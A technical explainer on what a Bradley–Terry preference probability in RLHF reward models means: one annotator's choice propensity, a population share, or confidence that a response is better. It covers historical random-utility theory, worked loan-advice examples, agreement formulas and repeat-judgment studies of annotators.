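# What a Bradley–Terry preference probability means: one person's choice, a share of people, or confidence that a response is better

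## The preference probability and its three readings

The Bradley–Terry model is a formula that turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other in a comparison. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and statisticians have used it to rank sports teams, chess players and consumer products. Developers of language models now use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where human judgments about pairs of answers are used to train a reward model, which then scores answers to train the language model. When the reward model scores one answer slightly above another, the formula converts the gap into a number such as 0.6, which engineers usually describe as the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The meaning of that probability is less settled. It could be how often one person would choose that answer, the share of people who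 prefer it, or how confident anyone should be that it is better.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare two responses to the same prompt and record the one they prefer. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. The reward model is usually a language model whose next-word output layer has been replaced by one that outputs this score. Finally, developers train the fine-tuned language model to produce responses that score highly.

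Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward difference is r(A) − r(B), and its sigmoid is the preference probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because only the difference matters.

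Taking the logarithm of the odds converts a preference probability back into a reward difference. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) gives the relation as log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B). If the probability that A is preferred is 0.6, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the reward model has scored A 0.405 points above B. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. On the Elo scale, odds of 1.5 correspond to a lead of about 70 points.

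Training minimizes a log loss, which for each recorded comparison is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the model assigns A a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 when the annotator picks A and 0.92 when the annotator picks B. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome. A win for A therefore shifts the scores toward A with weight 0.4, and a win for B shifts them toward B with weight 0.6. These shifts cancel when A wins six times in ten, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the preference probability settles at the fraction of labels that went to A, regardless of why the other labels went to B.

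The records are sparse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports a team of about 40 contractors and some 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and every pair within a ranking became one comparison with one winner (a hard label). Christiano and colleagues also let people mark two items as equally good, and stored such a tie as half a vote for each, a simple soft label. Neither scheme asks many people about every pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with public chatbot leaderboards, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons for the average model. In reward modeling, a response is typically compared with only one other,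 once. A preference probability of 0.6 is therefore a network's prediction from the text of two responses, not a tally of votes on them. That prediction may be poor, and the three readings differ on what is being predicted.

### Three things that 0.6 could describe

Suppose a user writes that a friend borrowed money months ago and has not paid it back, and asks what to do. Answer A advises raising the matter openly and agreeing on a repayment date. Answer B advises dropping a light hint and waiting another month. The reward model scores A 0.405 points higher than B, so the preference probability for A is 0.6.

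On the **choice-propensity reading**, 0.6 is how often one annotator would pick A if asked the same question repeatedly. In the pure case, every annotator picks A 60% of the time. One annotator's choice can vary because someone who thinks mostly of the money today may think mostly of the friendship tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues describe a single human overseer and use the difference in predicted reward to estimate the probability that this person will choose one item over the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) states explicitly that the model's random term allows a decision maker to respond differently when shown the same pair again.

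The **population-share reading** takes 0.6 as the fraction of a stated population that prefers A. In the pure case, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B, so the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn from the population. Sun and colleagues call this the canonical interpretation of the formula in preference learning. In their version, each annotator's choice is fixed given that annotator's own bias toward one response or the other, and the randomness comes from who is judging. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats reward learning as a search for scores whose pairwise probabilities approximate those of a population. The population needs to be named because shares can differ between groups. The InstructGPT labelers, for example, had passed a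 screening test, so the share among them may differ from the share among users.

On the **confidence reading**, 0.6 is how sure one should be, given the evidence so far, that A is in fact the better response. Here, one of the two answers would serve the user better, by getting the money back with the friendship intact, but nobody yet knows which. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes close to this reading. It treats the quality of each response as an uncertain score, defines the preference probability as the chance that one score exceeds the other, and obtains Bradley–Terry as a special case.

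The confidence reading requires a standard of "better" beyond what annotators chose. Such a standard is easy to find for a question with a checkable answer, but not for advice about a friend. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proposes using the evaluation a person would give after processing all the relevant information, and treats actual choices as imperfect measurements of it. Choices can differ widely from the standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may favor a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. A majority of annotators can therefore be mistaken about A on the confidence reading, whereas on the population-share reading the probability is just the share of people who prefer A.

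Some published descriptions fit more than one reading. The InstructGPT paper describes the reward difference as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one response to the other, and "a human labeler" could mean either one person who wavers or a person drawn at random from a divided group. But the readings predict different results if someone collects more data on the loan question.

| Reading | Ask the same person again | Ask new people | Gather better evidence on which answer works |
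|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-propensity | Each person's answers split about 60 to 40 | The same split appears in each new person | The number stays at 0.6 |
| Population-share | Each person repeats their earlier answer | The estimate closes in on the population's share, 0.6 | The number stays at 0.6 |
| Confidence | Little changes, unless the person has looked harder or learned something | The number moves, so far as the new judgments carry independent information | The number moves toward 1 if A is better and toward 0 if B is |

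More data is useful on every reading, but for different reasons. If 0.6 is a population share, a random sample of 100 people estimates it with a standard error of about five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 with an error of about half a point, but the estimate stays near 0.6. Good evidence should move the probability itself toward 0 or 1 only on the confidence reading, though misleading evidence can temporarily move it the wrong way.

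The share of people who vote for A can differ greatly from the confidence that A is better. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, and that A and B started out equally likely to be the better one. A single vote for A then justifies a confidence of 0.6. Each vote for A adds 0.405 to the log odds, and each vote for B subtracts 0.405. If 60 of 100 people choose A, the surplus of 20 votes brings the log odds to 8.1, and confidence in A passes 0.999, while the vote share is still 60%. This result depends heavily on the votes being independent. If the annotators lean toward A because it is longer, they share one error, and a hundred of their votes may provide little more evidence than one.

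The two "stays at 0.6" entries in the last column of the table need a qualification. If a study found that open conversations recover far more loans than hints do, and the annotators were shown it, many would probably switch to A, and a new survey might find 80%. That figure would describe the annotators' choices once they knew about the study, and 0.6 would still correctly describe how they chose before.

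Real annotators can combine the pure cases. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models each annotator as having their own reward function and answering noisily, especially when the two responses are close, and it draws an annotator at random for every query. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also models noise within each annotator and pools the data across annotators. If half the annotators pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, the pooled figure is again 0.6, although no single annotator picks A with that probability.

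### Probability and strength of preference

We can't tell from 0.6 alone how much better A is, on any of the three readings. This is clearest when 0.6 is a share of people. The 60% who choose A may find it only marginally better, while the 40% who choose B think A would wreck the friendship. Suppose each supporter of A gains one unit if A is chosen over B, and each supporter of B gains ten if B is chosen over A. Among 100 people, A then has the larger share, but B has the larger total benefit, 400 units against 60. The share would still be 60% if A's supporters cared a lot and B's only a little, so a 60% share is no sign that anyone likes A only slightly more. Confidence that a response is better is also separate from how much better it is. Someone can be almost certain that one answer is better because it lacks a typo, and hardly care about the difference.

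The probability tracks strength of preference most closely on the choice-propensity reading, because people tend to waver between options that they value about equally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts shows a quantifiable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also warn that some answers come from people who have no preference, and that the usual models do not distinguish these answers from weak preferences. Even when a person has real preferences, the frequency also depends on noise in their judgments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that choice probabilities determine only the ratio of the reward gap to that noise. A gap of 0.405 with a noise scale of 1 gives 0.6, and so does a gap of 4.05 with a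 noise scale of 10. Two long, confusing answers that differ in something important could therefore produce the same 60% as two short ones that hardly differ.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that how often people choose a response doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with it, and nearly everyone will choose accurate health information over dangerous misinformation. Both choices have a frequency near 100%, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. To measure strength directly, they asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected answers from five labelers on more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on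 choices alone. This is some evidence that the amounts contain information that the choices lack. The test is not very severe, because only the first model had trained on the quantity that both had to predict and the labelers didn't actually pay, but the argument from the spelling mistake doesn't depend on the experiment.

The strength of a preference matters whenever a decision involves risk. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that can take either a safe action with mediocre results or a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Choosing between them requires knowing how much people prefer one outcome to another, not just which one they prefer. Annotators sometimes supply this information. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, recounts that early data collection for Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point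 scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. He adds that almost everyone reduces such records to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### When a reading supports a practice

Developers train on preference probabilities, filter data with them and use them to compare models. Whether these practices make sense can depend on which of the three readings is true. A reading *supports* a practice when the practice would serve its stated aim if the reading were true. For example, developers might show each annotator the same pair twice to estimate the 0.6 more precisely. The choice-propensity reading supports this practice because each answer is a fresh draw from the same tendency. The population-share reading does not, because in the pure case an annotator's second answer only repeats the first, so the money would be better spent on a new annotator.

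The definition has to include the aim because a reading alone does not determine which practice to follow. Suppose that 60% of users prefer open talk about the loan (A) and 40% prefer the hint (B). A developer who wants as many users as possible to get the answer they prefer should follow majority rule and always give A, which satisfies 60 users in 100. A developer who wants each view to appear in proportion to its support would give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. On average, only 52 users in 100 then get the answer they prefer, but the minority's preference is also represented. The population-share reading supports both practices, and the choice between their aims is a question of fairness that cannot be answered from the probability. Under the confidence reading, if A is the better answer with probability 0.6, giving B 40% of the time lowers the chance of giving the better answer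 from 60% to 52%, and there is no minority whose claim could justify the loss.

The cause of a split can matter as much as its size. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They argue that personalized models may be appropriate if people divide 60 to 40 over the loan because they hold different values. If the split arises because people understood the instructions differently, the remedy is to rewrite them.

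## Theory: why one vote per pair cannot separate the readings

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an assumption about how judgments vary at random. The formula is the same whether the variation comes from one person whose evaluation shifts from moment to moment or from lasting differences between people. A dataset with one vote per pair therefore can't show which of the two produced a preference probability of 0.6. Asking the same people again can distinguish them, and surprisingly few people are needed.

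### Two derivations of the same formula

Take a single annotator first. On any given occasion, this person's evaluation of a response is the response's score plus a random shift:

U(A) = r(A) + e(A) and U(B) = r(B) + e(B).

The annotator picks whichever response has the higher evaluation at that moment. The shifts are independent of each other and take new values every time. They follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a shift falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

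A change of variable makes the rest easy. Let T = exp(−U), so that a higher evaluation means a smaller T. If the shift is Gumbel, T behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate, and the rate is exp(r). Picking the response with the higher evaluation is then the same as picking the one whose event happens first. When two such events race, each wins with a probability proportional to its rate, which gives

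P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

In the loan example, the rates are in the ratio 1.5 to 1, so A wins 60% of the time. The gap in scores is 0.405, much smaller than the standard deviation of the difference between two random Gumbel shifts, which is about 1.8.

Now suppose that nobody ever wavers. Sun and colleagues derive the formula for this case from three assumptions. Each response has one definite score. Annotator i adds a personal bias to each score, b(A, i) and b(B, i), and always chooses the response with the higher total. Finally, the difference between the two biases varies across the population according to the standard logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. Annotator i chooses A whenever

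b(B, i) − b(A, i) < r(A) − r(B),

and the share of people who satisfy this condition is sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). In the loan example, everyone whose bias toward B is smaller than 0.405 picks A, today and next month, and these people make up 60% of the population.

When people compare more than two responses, an annotator's bias between A and C must equal the bias between A and B plus the bias between B and C. These biases can't all be independent logistic variables, because the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Sun and colleagues resolve this by giving each annotator an independent Gumbel bias for each response. The algebra is then the same as for the wavering annotator, except that the random draw happens once per person instead of once per occasion. They can therefore call the version in which each person's biases are fixed canonical and still note that random comparisons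 lead to the same model.

Independence across pairs is a strong assumption about people's biases. Someone who favors candor about a loan probably favors candor about an unpaid invoice too, but if their biases were independent, knowing their answer on the loan would not help us predict their answer on the invoice. The assumption is harmless for a single pair but matters when we follow one annotator across many pairs.

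The shape of the random variation also can't be used to identify its source. If the shifts are normal instead of Gumbel, the same steps give a formula with the cumulative normal curve in place of the sigmoid, and that curve can also describe either one person whose choices vary or a population whose members disagree. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

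### From one observer to a population

The ambiguity is older than the Bradley–Terry paper. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that the impression an item makes on the observer, such as a weight or a handwriting specimen, varies each time, and he used the proportion of judgments favoring one item over another to measure the distance between the two. His Case I applies the equation to a single observer who judges every pair many times, and Case II applies it to a group in which each observer judges every pair once.

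Thurstone recognized that this step required an extra assumption. He could define the scale so that a single observer's impressions followed a normal distribution, but he had to assume that the impressions of a group did. He considered this assumption probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English compositions, and he added the condition that the group must not be "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A population divided over whether friends should talk openly about money seems to be such a group.

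His later work covers both cases. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* treats showing a pair repeatedly to one subject and showing it once to each member of a group as two ways to obtain the same proportion. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applies the law to a group of observers who each judged once, on a topic where one would expect prejudices for and against.

R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula in a different way in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. The chooser in his rule is one individual, as the title suggests. Each option has a strength, and the person chooses each of two options with probability proportional to its strength, so strengths of 3 and 2 give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The logarithm of a strength is a score r. The psychologist Gordon Bower, in *A Consideration of Two Combination Rules*, compared this rule with Thurstone's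 as an account of how competing responses of known strength combine into a choice.

Economists took up the idea around 1960 under the name random utility. *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) traces it to papers by Jacob Marschak and by Henry Block with Marschak, and shows that they also describe one person's choices. Marschak stated that every concept in his paper concerned "a single given person" unless he specified otherwise. Block and Marschak assume that this person ranks all the options on each occasion, but that the ranking may change between occasions. The probability that the person chooses an option is the total probability of the rankings that put it first.

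In an example from Batley, a person chooses among three options on five occasions. One option always has a utility of 2, another always has a utility of 3, and the third has a utility of 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two. The person therefore chooses the second option on three of the five occasions, which gives it a probability of 0.6. Squaring every utility leaves all five choices unchanged, so the 0.6 depends only on the rankings. If the five rows of Batley's table instead describe five people who each choose once, the numbers stay the same, but 0.6 is now the share of people who choose the second option.

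Daniel McFadden made this substitution in work written in 1968 and published in 1975. According to Batley, McFadden recast the model of one individual making repeated choices as a model of the choices of a population. His reasons were practical, since economists were more interested in markets than in individuals and had data on markets. The theory predicts the same proportions either way, so Batley calls the change fairly innocuous in theoretical terms, and it made forty years of applied work possible. But the change matters to anyone who needs to know whether each person would repeat their choice.

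The equivalence extends well beyond Bradley–Terry, to all random utility models. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) defines random utility probabilities as those we can generate by drawing a "choice type" from a fixed distribution and then making the choice that type always makes. Every set of these probabilities is therefore a weighted average of deterministic choices. We can think of the types as different people or as one person's successive moods.

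Reward modeling has inherited both interpretations. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* builds on random utility theory, citing Manski's *The structure of random utility models* (1977). It obtains Bradley–Terry by requiring each response's score to follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. It then interprets a wide distribution of scores as uncertainty in the model, and a distribution with several peaks as disagreement among annotators. But a wide distribution with one peak could also describe annotators whose opinions are spread out evenly, and training on pairs with one winner each does not show whether the width reflects the model's uncertainty or the annotators' differing opinions.

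### What one vote leaves out

Let p(i) be the probability that annotator i picks A over B, and let p be the average of p(i) over the population. If everyone wavers in the same way, p(i) is, say, 0.6 for all of them. If everyone is fixed, p(i) is 1 for some people and 0 for the rest. If we draw one annotator at random and record one vote, it goes to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, regardless of how p(i) varies around its average.

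More annotators do not help if each of them votes once. The probability that N different people produce a particular sequence of votes, with k of them for A, is

p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k).

This is the likelihood, which statistical fitting maximizes, and it contains only the average. One vote from each of a million people can determine p to be 0.6 to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the result will still fit both a population where nobody ever changes their mind and one where everybody constantly does.

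The probability of a single vote is linear in p(i), so its average across people depends only on the average of p(i). Two votes from the same person bring in p(i) squared, whose average also depends on how widely p(i) varies. This is why repeated votes help separate the readings.

The same limit applies when the votes come from many different pairs. The training loss multiplies together one probability per comparison, and each probability is an average over annotators. Sun and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the network and on the smoothness of the true rewards, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, even though each response appears in only one comparison. But these true probabilities are the average p for each pair, and the theorem holds whether annotators have fixed choices or waver.

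If a dataset records which annotator judged each pair, however, stable differences between annotators who judge many pairs can show up as patterns, such as one labeler picking the blunter answer nearly every time. Three comparisons by one person can also help separate the readings, even if no pair is repeated. Someone with fixed evaluations who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Someone whose evaluations get new random shifts for each comparison can choose in a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, and does so a quarter of the time if the three responses have equal scores. But standard reward-model training doesn't use annotator identities, and some ways of collecting data rule out cycles. The InstructGPT labelers, for example, ranked several responses at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

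### What a second answer adds

Suppose we show the pair to two different people. Both pick A with probability p × p, and both pick B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The between-person agreement is the sum of the two:

between-person agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.6, two people agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, only slightly more often than two fair coins would match. This probability is the same whether individuals waver or hold firm, opposing preferences.

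Now show the pair twice to the same person. If the person's two answers are independent draws from their own p(i), they match with probability p(i)² + (1 − p(i))². Averaging over the population brings in the average of p(i)², which equals p² plus the variance of p(i). After collecting terms, we get

within-person agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2 × variance of p(i).

The gap between the two kinds of agreement is therefore twice the variance of the individual probabilities. The following examples show this gap for three populations in which 60% of single votes go to A.

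| Population | Variance of p(i) | Between-person agreement | Within-person agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Half pick A with probability 0.9, half with probability 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The variance is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here, and reaches that maximum only when each person's choice is fixed. The variance divided by this maximum is the share of variation in single votes that is due to stable differences between people. In the middle row, this share is 0.09 / 0.24, or 37.5%, and the remaining 62.5% comes from people wavering.

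A small experiment could tell these populations apart. If 100 people judge the same pair twice, the standard error of their within-person agreement is at most five percentage points, while the agreement rates in the table's rows are 18 and 30 points apart. Researchers who pool repeats over many pairs need to compute within-person and between-person agreement on the same pairs. If they measured repeats on easy pairs and disagreement between people on hard ones, people's preferences would look more fixed than they are.

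The calculation assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgment. An annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which raises within-person agreement even if the annotator has no stable preference. An annotator who has since reconsidered the question or learned something may permanently change their answer, which lowers agreement even though they never wavered in the way the choice-propensity reading describes. Researchers measuring repeat agreement therefore need to choose the interval between the two showings carefully.

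Two answers per person still do not fully determine how p(i) is distributed. Imagine a population in which 37.5% of people have firm views, split 60 to 40 in favor of A, and the other 62.5% pick A with probability 0.6 each time. Its within-person agreement is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.52 = 0.70, the same as in the middle row of the table, although nobody in the middle row has a completely firm view. A third answer would separate the two populations only slightly, since 37.8% of people in the middle row would choose A all three times, compared with 36.0% in the imagined population. Each further answer provides information about one more feature of the distribution, but the differences become so small that detecting them requires a lot of data.

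So far, p has been the probability for one particular pair, but a reward model's 0.6 may be an average over many pairs that the network represents in much the same way. Suppose it represents ten loan questions this way, and everyone would choose the candid answer on six and the hint on the other four. One vote per question still gives 60% for candor, but two people who see the same question always agree. If between-person agreement on such a set of pairs is clearly above 0.52, people are responding to differences between the pairs that the network doesn't capture, and better features or more training data could move its predictions toward 0 or 1. This uncertainty is epistemic and resembles the confidence reading, but it is about how people would vote rather than which answer is better.

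### Why a mixture of people need not follow the formula

Bradley–Terry also constrains how the probabilities for different pairs are related. The reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. A mixture of people can violate this constraint even if each person in it obeys the formula.

Take three answers to the loan question and two groups of equal size. In one group, A is ahead of B by 3 points and B is ahead of C by 3 points. In the other group, A is behind B by 1 point and B is behind C by 1 point. The pooled probability that A beats B is the average of the two groups' probabilities:

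(sigmoid(3) + sigmoid(−1)) / 2 = (0.953 + 0.269) / 2 = 0.611.

B beats C with the same probability. A probability of 0.611 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.45, so the formula puts A ahead of C by 0.90 and predicts that A will win 71.1% of the time. The true share is

(sigmoid(6) + sigmoid(−2)) / 2 = (0.998 + 0.119) / 2 = 0.558.

The prediction misses by 15 percentage points because people pool their votes, not their scores. Members of the group that likes A choose A over B 95% of the time, so doubling their reward difference raises their support for A by less than 5 points. Doubling the other group's smaller difference lowers that group's support for A by 15 points.

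Replacing the sigmoid with another curve would not fix this. Batley describes a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two probabilities. Any model that gives each response one score and converts score differences into probabilities through a single increasing curve satisfies this condition. The mixture violates it because 0.558 is smaller than 0.611.

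A reward model trained on equal numbers of votes for all three pairs cannot match all three vote shares. The scores with the lowest log loss place A about 0.23 above B and B about 0.23 above C. The model's preference probability is then 0.557 for A over B, where the true share is 0.611, and 0.612 for A over C, where the true share is 0.558. The model therefore predicts a closer split between A and B than between A and C, when the reverse is true. Training on a pair that shares no responses with other pairs brings its preference probability to the fraction of votes, but when pairs overlap, one score per response may be too few numbers to match every fraction.

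Such a failure could come from a divided population or from a single person. Someone who is in a candid mood half the time and a cautious mood the other half, and whose reward differences in each mood match those of the two groups, would generate exactly the same proportions. A good fit to Bradley–Terry doesn't show that everyone is alike either, because people who always choose the same way fit it exactly if their biases are independent Gumbel draws. The test can reject the idea that one set of scores with standard noise describes the votes, but it can't identify the source of the variation. The test can't be run on most reward datasets. When each response appears in only one comparison, there is no third pair on which to check the prediction.

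### Separating the mean of a reward from its spread

A Bradley–Terry reward model has only one way to register a split vote, which is to move the two scores closer together. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a model with more room. In their Gaussian reward model, the evaluation of each response follows a normal distribution with its own mean r and its own standard deviation s, which is close to Thurstone's original law. The preference probability is

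P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A response that provokes very different reactions would have a large s, and a bland response would have a small one.

Comparisons alone do not determine these means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that every preference probability stays the same if we add the same constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. As before, a gap ten times as large with ten times the noise gives 0.6. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the original and changed values give the same probability for every possible comparison. Bradley–Terry avoids the problem of scale by fixing the size of the noise in advance, by convention rather than from evidence about annotators.

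Thurstone dealt with the same two freedoms by choosing one specimen's value as the zero of his scale and its standard deviation as the unit. He counted 2n − 2 remaining unknowns for n specimens, assuming that the fluctuations in the two impressions are uncorrelated. Comparing every specimen with every other gives n(n − 1)/2 proportions, so at least four specimens are needed, with six unknowns and six proportions. Two responses that people compare only with each other leave two unknowns and one proportion, and a single vote gives only a very rough estimate of that proportion. A network's estimate of the spread of such a response must therefore come from the response's resemblance to other responses.

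Fang and colleagues add a different kind of label to fix the zero and the unit. Each response receives two yes-or-no judgments, on whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t1 and whether it exceeds a higher threshold t2. This amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, and let z1 and z2 be the points at which the cumulative normal curve reaches q1 and q2. The model implies that

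r − t1 = s × z1 and r − t2 = s × z2.

These are two equations in two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other gives

s = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2) and r = t1 + s × z1.

For example, suppose the low threshold is 0 and the high one is 1, and answer A passes the low threshold 69.1% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Then z1 is 0.5 and z2 is 0, so A has a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 1. If answer B passes 66.8% and 28.6% of the time, z1 is 0.434 and z2 is −0.566, so B has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.434. With these values, the formula for comparisons gives a preference probability of 0.6 for A. The pass rates show that A has the higher average and also divides opinion more, and we could not have learned either from the 0.6.

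The example also shows why one threshold is not enough to determine the scale. If all the means and standard deviations double, A still passes the threshold at 0 with probability 69.1%, because the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation is unchanged. But its probability of passing the threshold at 1 rises from 50% to about 60%, so adding this second threshold reveals the change of scale.

The thresholds identify how widely evaluations of a response vary, but unlike repeated judgments, they don't separate variation within people from variation between them. If each label comes from a different person, s combines the two. Suppose that in one population everyone agrees on average but each person wavers with a standard deviation of 2, while in another nobody wavers but people's fixed evaluations have a standard deviation of 2. Both populations have the same pass rates, so the estimate of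 s is the same.

The proof also assumes that the threshold labels reflect the same varying evaluation that drives the comparisons. Existing preference datasets often lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues construct them from scores given to each response by another reward model, a language model acting as judge or human annotators, and cut the range of scores at two quantiles. Their simulation, in which the true values are known, recovers both the mean and the variance, and they also report gains when training on real data. But another reward model gives each response one fixed score, which does not vary from person to person or from day to day. With labels of that kind, the estimated spread may reflect how well the new model can predict the other model's scores more than any variation among people. Measuring human variation would take threshold judgments from many people, and separating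 each person's wavering from disagreement between people would take a second judgment from each of them.

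## Repeated judgments by the same person

When Christiano and colleagues trained reward models in 2017, they assumed that the person giving feedback sometimes answers at random. Their model describes a single human who watches two clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picks the better one. In practice, contractors did this work after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison. People working at that speed will sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the other is plainly better, but the Bradley–Terry formula implies that such mistakes all but vanish once the reward difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human decides by what amounts to a coin toss. The formula becomes

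P(A chosen) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05.

The probability now stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The change is small for close pairs, since a choice frequency of 0.6 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.45 instead of 0.405. The adjustment matters most when the annotator makes an obvious mistake. If the model scores A ten points above B and the annotator picks B, the log loss is 10 under the plain formula and 3 under the adjusted one. With the adjusted formula, the training step hardly changes the scores.

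The adjusted formula allows for two kinds of variation within one person. People waver between clips of similar value, and do so less as the reward difference grows, but the chance of a slip stays the same. The 10% was an assumption, applied equally to every contractor and every pair. To measure how much real annotators waver or slip, researchers have to ask them the same question more than once.

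### What a repeat study needs

*Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of natural language processing research, found that researchers often report agreement between annotators as a measure of data quality but rarely report how consistently each annotator repeats their own judgments.

A test of the choice-propensity reading has to show the same person the same prompt and the same two responses more than once. It should hide the person's earlier choice and leave enough time between showings for them to judge afresh instead of remembering it. It should also swap the responses between left and right, because people can favor a position without knowing it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

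Suppose an annotator has no view about the loan answers and picks the left-hand response 70% of the time. If the comparison is repeated in the same order, the annotator picks the same response both times with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which looks like a faint preference. If the researchers swap the sides, picking the same response twice requires choosing left once and right once, which has probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Agreement below one half suggests a habit of favoring one side, which repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal.

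When a person judges the same pair twice, studies should report matches, reversals and ties separately. If the person says "A" and later "about the same", researchers can count a mismatch, count half a match or drop the pair, and each choice gives a different agreement rate. Separate counts let readers apply whichever rule they need. Annotators also differ in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. The rate of choosing the item labeled A also ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators, although this alone doesn't establish a habit of favoring that position, since the A items may have been better.

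### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a repeat study of chatbot responses. The main study tested whether people prefer a chatbot's answers when it draws on personal information about them. Participants supplied their own past ChatGPT queries and a personal profile. For each query, they compared two answers from the same language model, one written with access to entries from the profile and one without. The scale had five points: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better and B much better.

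Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted how often a participant preferred the same response in both sessions, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Choice probability this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
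| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that nobody answered with a tie and that everyone chose the favored response in each pair with the same probability p. With p = 0.8, within-person agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the overall rate in the study.

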